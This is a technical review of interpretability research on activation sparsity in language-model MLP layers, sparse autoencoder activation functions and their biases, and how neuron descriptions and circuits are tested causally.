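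The experiments applied the rule in every MLP layer and tested the models on nine tasks, such as science questions and sentence completion. A model's "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives critical sparsity, in percent, for the activations (the products of gate and up values), the gate outputs alone and the inputs to the layer. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow instructions.

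| Model | Activations, pretrained | Activations, instruction-tuned | Gate outputs, pretrained | Layer inputs, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 23 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 84 | 53 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 62 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 44 | 17 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 69 | 40 | 54 |

Larger models generally tolerated more removal, but the pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters tolerated 71%, more than the one with 32 billion. Instruction tuning raised the tolerance of the larger Gemma and Llama models but lowered it at four of the six Qwen2.5 sizes, although Szatkowski and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across model families.

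The last two columns suggest that the activation function is not the main source of this tolerance. Most models tolerated the removal of more layer inputs than gate outputs, even though the inputs come from the residual stream and have not yet passed through this layer's activation function. The gated unit's multiplication probably matters more, because it widens the gap between large and small values. For example, 3 × 3 is 9 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, so a tenfold difference becomes a hundredfold one.

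A level of sparsity that preserves average accuracy may still harm a particular ability, because critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks. *Prox* used perplexity, which also reflects changes in the model's confidence. Keeping only the strongest 30% of activations in each layer raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models it tested. Recent methods, including Prox, try to save computation by predicting which neurons will be nearly inactive before computing them in full.

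Choosing which activations to remove is harder when only the gate values are available, because a small gate value can still produce a large activation if the up value is large. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) kept only the neurons with the strongest 15% of gate outputs in Llama-3.2-3B, and the model's average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Training the model on 30 billion more tokens with the same restriction raised its accuracy to 61.2%.

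The trained model still used SiLU, but 85% of its neurons were off for each token. At the same sparsity and with 20 billion tokens of further training, this method reached 60.8%, compared with 59.8% for switching the model to ReLU. High sparsity therefore doesn't require ReLU, though it does require some kind of hard cutoff. In Yin and Li's models, the cutoff works like an additional activation function that compares each neuron with the rest of its layer.

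### Why does training turn so many neurons off?

Dead neurons account for some of the zeros. In Lomeli and colleagues' ReLU model, a large fraction of neurons had gate weight vectors less than a thousandth of the average length. Models that started training with SiLU had no such neurons, which may partly explain why they had fewer zeros after the switch to ReLU.

But dead neurons can't explain most of the sparsity. The model that switched late from SiLU still had 80% zeros. In Cetin and colleagues' penalized model, over 30% of neurons were dead, but only 29 of the about 3,900 living neurons per layer were active for an average token. When the researchers kept resetting the gate weights of dead neurons toward random values, almost all neurons stayed alive, but the average number active was still 29.

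Pressure to keep activations small is another possible cause of sparsity, which Cetin and colleagues tested directly by penalizing activations during training. As they strengthened the penalty, the number of active neurons fell, until layers averaged less than one per token. Timing also mattered. When they introduced the penalty only after 5,000 training steps, 108 neurons per layer remained active, even though the final penalty was much stronger. Such pressure can therefore produce sparsity, but 84% of the ordinary ReLU model's activations were zero without any penalty.

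In 2023, Peng and colleagues proposed a theoretical explanation for sparsity that does not need a penalty. They connected sparsity to flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely increase the error. A connection is plausible because if a neuron's activation is zero, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on the output for that input. Inactive neurons therefore make the network less sensitive to changes in those weights. To test whether flatness causes sparsity, researchers would have to vary flatness while keeping the activation function and the data the same, which none of the comparisons above did.

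The data may also be a reason for sparsity. A neuron that detects something rare, such as a chemical name, should be off for most tokens. Consistent with this, Cetin and colleagues found that pieces of web addresses and of contractions, such as "doi" and "couldn", activated the fewest neurons. What follows these pieces is usually easy to predict. Words that carry more information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most. The first few tokens of a text, which have little or no context before them, also activated far more neurons than later ones. This evidence is only correlational and comes from a model with a penalty.

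Larger models with the penalty were also sparser. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 with 2 billion, although the layers were equally wide. The larger models had more layers and saw four times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and data.

### Is an inactive neuron a suppressed feature?

A zero does not show why a neuron is off. Suppose a ReLU neuron should detect banks in the financial sense. It adds 1 if the word "bank" is present and subtracts 2 if the text is about rivers:

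| "Bank" present | Text about rivers | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | −2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is off in three of the four cases, but it suppresses a signal from the word "bank" only in the last one. The first and third had no such signal. A sparsity count treats all three zeros alike, and only the separate contributions to the pre-activation distinguish them. Even in the last case, the residual stream and other neurons may still carry the word. The zero is also useful because it rules out the financial meaning.

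A neuron that is silent for one input may respond strongly to the next, so it is dead only if it is silent for every input. Researchers can test only a limited number of inputs. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it stayed off for a whole training step of about a million tokens. By that standard, a neuron that responds to something found once in ten million tokens would usually be counted as dead. Lomeli and colleagues looked for near-zero gate weights, which are stronger evidence because hardly any input could then produce a sizable gate value.

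In SiLU and GELU models, a neuron's weak activation may also matter. The neuron's effect on the residual stream is its activation times its output weights, so an activation of 0.1 with output weights of length 10 has as much effect as an activation of 1 with output weights of length 1. Many weak activations can also add up. For example, 1,000 neurons with identical output weights and activations of 0.01 together have twice the effect of one such neuron with an activation of 5.

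In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, models needed certain neurons for grammar, and the outputs that mattered were all smaller than 0.3 in size. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore have classed those outputs as inactive.

### When a sparser MLP moves computation into attention

Designers can also make an MLP layer sparse by dividing it into several smaller networks, called experts, and sending each token to only one or a few of them. *Sparsity Moves Computation* examines how such a mixture of experts affects the rest of the model. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, one digit at a time. The mixture-of-experts models had four experts, which together had about as many parameters as an ordinary MLP layer. When each token went to one expert, it could use only a quarter of the neurons.

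Ordinary and expert models alike learned to solve the task perfectly. The researchers then set the MLP layer's output to zero and counted how many digits were still correct, averaged over five training runs:

| MLP layer during training | Digits correct without it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% |
| Gated | 9.7% |
| Ordinary, a quarter as wide | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one per token | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one per token, with random routing | 49.1% |
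| Four experts, two per token | 18.7% |

Without the MLP layer, the model must rely on attention, so attention had learned to do more of the addition in the models with one expert per token. Reducing the width explains about 12 percentage points of the difference between the ordinary and expert models, and dividing the neurons among experts explains the other 21 or so. A router with fixed random weights had about the same effect as a trained one, so the experts did not need to specialize in a meaningful way.

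With attention frozen at its random starting weights, the expert layer learned to solve the task by itself, so the experts were large enough for it. When both parts could learn, training still shifted some of the work to attention.

Using SiLU or GELU made no material difference, so routing caused the effect, not the activation function. A ReLU layer may not have the same effect, because any of its neurons that aren't dead can still activate for any token, whereas three quarters of the expert layer is unavailable from the start. The effect also depended on the task. When the models had to count repeated symbols, accuracy without the MLP layer was near chance for every design, because attention could not do the MLP layer's part of the computation.

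## Do the activation functions in sparse autoencoders decide which features are found?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on a finished model's activations to separate the features mixed together in them. Researchers developed the method because of superposition, in which features share neurons and so cannot be read from single neurons. At the word "Canada", for example, the residual stream might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C", and the autoencoder should recover all three.

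Let x be the vector of activations at one layer. The autoencoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

and then reconstructs x as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of a hidden neuron, called a latent to distinguish it from the model's own neurons. Each latent has a direction, its column of W_dec, and these directions form the dictionary. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active at a time, for the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

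The activation function f affects the sparse autoencoder just as it affects the model under study. A latent can be zero because its feature is absent or because f removed a signal that was weak or had the wrong sign. When f removes the signal, the model still has x, so the feature is missing only from the researcher's description.

### Four functions on the same input

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 0.2, 0.9, 3.0 and −2.5. With a threshold of 1 for JumpReLU and k = 2 for the last two functions, the outputs are:

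| Function | What it keeps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive value | (0.2, 0.9, 3.0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | values at or above the threshold | (0, 0, 3.0, 0) |
| TopK | the k largest values, if positive | (0, 0.9, 3.0, 0) |
| AbsTopK | the k values farthest from zero | (0, 0, 3.0, −2.5) |

ReLU keeps the 0.2, which may be noise. JumpReLU drops both small values, and training can give each latent its own threshold. TopK keeps the 0.9 only because at most one other latent has a larger value, so a latent's output depends on the other latents' values. AbsTopK is the only one of the four that keeps the −2.5, which takes the place of the 0.9. BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so some inputs can activate more latents than others.

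### The penalty behind each function

ReLU autoencoders are usually trained with an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations. This penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that the autoencoder underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Suppose the accurate activation is 3, λ is 1 and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. An activation of 3 has no reconstruction loss but a penalty of 3. The total is lowest at an activation of 2, where a reconstruction loss of 0.5 and a penalty of 2 add up to 2.5. In general, the best activation is λ below the accurate value, or zero if that value is less than λ.

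Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the other functions correspond to other penalties. They start from sparse coding, which takes a fixed dictionary D and looks for the z that minimizes ½‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), where R is the penalty. A standard algorithm first adjusts z to reduce the reconstruction error, giving a vector u. It then replaces u with the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z), and repeats both steps. Starting from z = 0, one round has the same form as an autoencoder's encoder, and the replacement step is the activation function:

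| Penalty | Resulting function |
|---|---|
| Sum of the activations, no negative values allowed | ReLU(u − λ) |
| Number of active latents, no negative values allowed | JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ) |
| At most k active latents, no negative values allowed | TopK |
| At most k active latents | AbsTopK |

For JumpReLU, a threshold of 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. Keeping the 0.9 would add 0.5 to the loss, while dropping it adds ½ × 0.9² = 0.405, so JumpReLU drops it. It keeps the 3.0, because keeping it also adds 0.5 but dropping it would add 4.5. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of an active latent, so there is no shrinkage. Ordinary ReLU corresponds to λ = 0, so the shrinkage in a ReLU autoencoder comes from the L1 penalty during training, not from the function alone.

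A single round gives the exact solution only if the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions. The correspondence therefore shows what kind of solution each function favors but doesn't guarantee that the encoder finds the best one.

### Each function assumes a shape

The activation function limits the shape of the set of inputs that can activate a latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that an autoencoder can give a concept its own latent only if the concept's inputs form a set with a shape the activation function allows. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents temperature along a line, one latent can pick out "hot" and another "cold", but no single latent can pick out "mild", which lies between them. With TopK, a latent is active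 in wedge-shaped regions whose borders depend on the competing latents. These regions suit concepts that differ in direction. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, however simple or complex the concept is.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested separability with clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single latent matched a cluster, with 1 meaning that the latent is active for all the points in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

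The second test used five clusters, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a k large enough for the most complex cluster was far too large for the simplest. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents and reached 80% for nearly every cluster.

Their alternative, SpaDE, uses distances instead of weighted sums. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the same space as x, and its score is −λ times the squared distance from x to that point. The sparsemax function then subtracts the same amount from every score, chosen so that the outputs add up to 1 after negative results are set to zero. Scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −3 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while scores of −0.2, −1.5 and −3 become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary, and a latent can cover a region surrounded by those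 of other latents.

SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. They also matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and matched image classes better than the other designs in the vision model DINOv2. But SpaDE relies on its own assumption that concepts lie at a distance from one another, and it sometimes split one cluster in two. The experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a word can be a noun, a country and the start of a sentence at once.

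A concept without its own latent may still be recoverable from several latents together. In the temperature example, an input is "mild" when the latents for "not cold" and "not hot" are both active. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when this is possible for ReLU. The answer depends on the convex hull of the concept's inputs, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. One latent is enough if this hull does not overlap the hull of all the other inputs. For a finite set of inputs, several latents are enough if the concept's hull contains none of the other inputs. In a test with a cluster surrounded by other inputs, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one ReLU latent to 0.89 with seven, and from 0.44 with one TopK latent to 0.96 with three.

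Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that detect a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the right tokens. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it had apparently learned something like "b near the start". In one TopK autoencoder, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". With TopK, such latents mostly had positive pre-activations on the tokens they missed, but k other latents ranked higher, so the activation function set the letter's latent to zero.

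### How many latents should be active?

Researchers call the average number of active latents L0 and often treat it as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that an autoencoder learns incorrect features when L0 is too high or too low. They built artificial data from 50 features with perpendicular directions, about 11 of them active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18 it mixed some features, and with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture.

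Mixing features in one latent lowers the reconstruction error because features often occur together. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, B is present in 60% of the inputs that contain A, and the autoencoder may use only one latent for these inputs. Ignoring biases, a latent for A alone misses B and has an average squared error of 0.6. A latent pointing halfway between A and B has no error when both are present and an error of 0.5 when A is alone, which averages to 0.2. In the experiment with an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73 and one with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, so a researcher who compared them on reconstruction would reject the correct one.

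Real models have no known correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, simple classifiers limited to a few latents worked best when the autoencoder's L0 was about 200, while many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK when L0 was too high, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. On artificial data, JumpReLU autoencoders stayed near the correct L0 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

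### Larger dictionaries give different latents

The number of latents also changes what an autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". One with nine can have a latent for each combination and activate only "blue square". If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and both activations are 1, merging them reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. Sparsity therefore favors the combined latent, even if the model handles color and shape separately.

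Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some latents from a larger dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller one had missed information. One such latent, for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest dictionary. Other latents overlapped with those already in the smaller dictionary and improved the reconstruction only when they replaced the overlapping ones.

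Leask and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original latents were more than sums of these parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

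### High scores for random networks

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has found something the model learned by running the same procedure on an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders on the original and randomized models. A language model described each latent from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which tokens in other passages would activate it.

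The trained and randomized versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had overlapping scores. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider for the smallest models.

A randomized transformer still carries information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe. In the trained models, however, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the randomized models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average description scores cannot show that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

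Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting direction. In others, the encoder or decoder weights stayed random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On targeted edits to the model's answers, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

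### What can better designs recover?

The true features are known in artificial data, so researchers can check directly how many an autoencoder finds. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. The way an autoencoder selects its latents can therefore determine whether it finds the features at all. But TopK isn't the best choice in general, since it did worse than ReLU on Hindupur and colleagues' clusters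 of different dimensions.

AbsTopK addresses the loss of negative values. Zhu and colleagues found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman", a contrast for which TopK would need two latents. Across four language models, AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. Part of that advantage comes from its design, because each AbsTopK latent can replace two TopK latents that point in opposite directions. It is also unclear how many features have a meaningful opposite, and "French poetry", for example, may not have one.

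Zhu and colleagues also report a marked advantage on the spurious correlation removal test, which measures whether switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on this test can fall as an autoencoder trains, and recommended against using the test. Among similar autoencoders, most of the 34 measures Chanin checked could not reliably distinguish one design from another, so small reported improvements are weak evidence.

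*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training algorithm that provably recovers every feature under certain assumptions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent is active. The proof assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and it requires some further conditions. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a version of the algorithm matched the best designs on reconstruction at a given sparsity. It also found more consistent features than TopK, whose results depend heavily on the random starting weights.

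Another approach is to improve the encoder. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that a single linear step can usually read about as many active features as Ivanitskiy and colleagues had calculated. Vompa's autoencoder refines its estimate over several steps and recovers features beyond that limit. But a more powerful encoder can also improve reconstruction without learning the features. In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that an encoder based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one after another, did this by exploiting interference between features.

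These proofs do not show that a language model's activations meet the assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can produce a reconstruction even when the activations violate them. For instance, days of the week form a circle in some models. The circle could be a single two-dimensional feature or the result of several correlated one-dimensional features, and a good reconstruction would not show which.

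## Can we say what a single neuron contributes, and test the description?

The direct contribution of a neuron in a transformer is easy to calculate. The neuron multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Describing that contribution in words is harder. A full description has to cover which inputs activate the neuron and how the added vector changes the model's predictions.

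Researchers can test a description in two ways. A correlational test compares it with the neuron's activations on existing text. A causal test changes something, such as an activation or the text, and checks whether the result fits the description. A description can pass a correlational test and still be misleading. For example, a neuron might be active at every mention of Paris but have no effect on any prediction, because no later layer uses its output.

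### Low scores in 2023

In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict their activations from the descriptions. About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Cammarata, who started the project. Also in 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

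Superposition seemed to explain these scores, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. Some recent work on neurons still starts from the same view. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns and revises its descriptions to cover each pattern. It scores the descriptions by how well predicted activations correlate with real ones.

### Circuits made of neurons

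A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder latents. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb than the incorrect one.

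To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average activation. Suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, and this gap falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the gap is 4.5 points with only the circuit intact, the circuit's "faithfulness" is 0.9. The reverse test sets only the neurons inside the circuit to their averages. If the gap then falls to 0.5 points, the "completeness" score is 0.1, where the ideal is 0. Both tests are causal, and they ran them on sentences they had not used to choose the neurons.

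About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These circuits were as small as the ones made of autoencoder latents. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each position in the text.

Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders partly because they measured the MLP layer in the wrong place, at its output, which is the sum of what all its neurons add to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations, after the non-linearity and before the output weights, and needed circuits only about a hundredth as large as those built from the output. Unlike the output, the activations have a privileged basis. A single active neuron can change nearly all of the output's 4,096 entries, so a circuit made of those entries needs many of them to capture one activation.

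### Passing credit back through SiLU

The rest of the gap came from how researchers choose the neurons. Ablating every neuron would take far too many runs, so they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. One common estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence. But a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so the estimate can be inaccurate when the activation function curves. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues ran it with ten backward passes.

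Their preferred method, RelP, takes only one. It replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the given input. For SiLU, which is zσ(z), RelP treats σ(z) as a constant. It also treats attention weights and the scaling factor in normalization as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals, as in a gated unit, RelP halves the gradient.

The table shows how this affects a single SwiGLU neuron. Each value's credit is the value times the slope of the activation with respect to that value.

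| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Ordinary credit, gate and up | RelP credit, gate and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 6.54 and 5.28 | 2.64 and 2.64 |
| −1.28 | 3 | −0.84 | 0 and −0.84 | −0.42 and −0.42 |

In the first row, the ordinary credits add up to more than twice the activation. In the second, the gate gets no credit because SiLU is at its minimum, where its slope is zero, although the gate value still determines how much of the up value gets through. RelP's credits always add up to the activation, so the total does not grow or shrink from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues used the linear version only to select neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

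### From Dallas to Austin

A second task used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model output the capital of another state.

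Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough on its own to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions. This is strong causal evidence about that neuron. The evidence about the whole circuit is weaker, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out more than 200 others.

The descriptions came from an earlier automated project, which kept the ones that best predicted when a neuron was active. They don't always reveal what the neuron does. For example, the description of one neuron in the "say Austin" group was "words ending in 'un'".

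*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project that took about 20 hours, found something similar in Gemma-2-2B. Neurons showed stable roles, such as tracking an entity, once the analysis was limited to those with large causal effects. Both studies selected neurons that matter for a chosen task, so neither can show how interpretable a typical neuron is.

### One main job for each sign

An essay by Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

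A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In a SwiGLU neuron, the two signs have opposite effects and can appear in unrelated contexts, so Cammarata counts them separately. The estimate is therefore weaker as a claim about whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, both poles could have one in as few as 80% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

The 1.7% and 90% figures also measure different things, so the rise can't be read directly as progress. The 2023 project tested whether a description could predict activations in an older model. The 2026 estimate comes from preliminary audits of how many jobs a pole had.

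The answer depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts the weaker activations could see several topics rather than just the Titanic. The auditing tool also made mistakes in the other direction, listing some of this neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often responding to signs that the next word would be "boat".

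Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters less than why features share a neuron. In the toy models of superposition, features could share a dimension simply because they seldom occurred together. If language models work the same way, the set of patterns a neuron detects may be arbitrary. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to detect neighboring ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

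The essay also returns to InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of cars, rather than mixtures of unrelated things.

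This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always forces unrelated concepts together. But people can find a connection between almost any two things, and "a V shape" is the kind they might find afterward. If judges in a blind comparison could not tell the real pairs of jobs from random ones, the connections would mean little.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Goodfire followed with a more technical paper in November.

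### How many activations can a model do without?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

One objection to neuron descriptions is that they cover only the strongest activations. A causal test can address this by measuring how much the weak activations matter together. If they have little effect, a description can leave them out. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its values or below the 3rd.

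They call the damage modest, but a 2.9% increase from a loss of 2 would raise perplexity by about 6%. An average over ordinary text can also hide serious damage to one ability. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, the neuron outputs that mattered for grammar were all small. Cammarata says weak activations usually come from related material. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. This may be true of most neurons, but it does not show that a description based on strong activations would predict the effects of weak ones.

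*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. It notes that the model also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. Goodfire's rule keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

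The group then applied this limit to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary, or "dense", models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they needed still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
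| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. But it has 36 times as many neurons in total, so there are about 20 times as many activations to explain. The percentage alone can therefore make the larger model look simpler.

Routing may also make neurons in experts look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It plans to test the 90%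 estimate directly.

### Modes, predictions and simulations

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of the argument over what counts as one concept by looking at what a neuron does in the network. They trace which earlier components drive an activation and how later ones use it, then group activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". Activations on passages about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in each. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the others. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

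AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

| Test | Procedure | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A judge model uses the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy | Correlational |
| Simulation | A model predicts strong activations token by token from the description, and researchers measure how much these predictions repair the damage from ablating the neuron | 73% of the repairable damage | Causal measure of a prediction |
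| Written input | A model writes new text intended to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of existing text | Causal, but only for the input |

The prediction test is the easiest to pass, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a particular neuron. A vague description such as "American geography" could distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, but not as easily from passages about Utah.

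Simulation gives better evidence because it weights errors by how much they affect the model, so mistakes at tokens where the neuron hardly matters count for little. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of this, a simulation that recovers 73% of the repairable damage undoes about 0.0058. The result still covers only one neuron at a time, and only its strong activations. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once, the errors could add up.

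Inputs written to match a description can show that the features it describes are enough to activate the neuron. The description may still be incomplete, because the neuron may also respond to other things.

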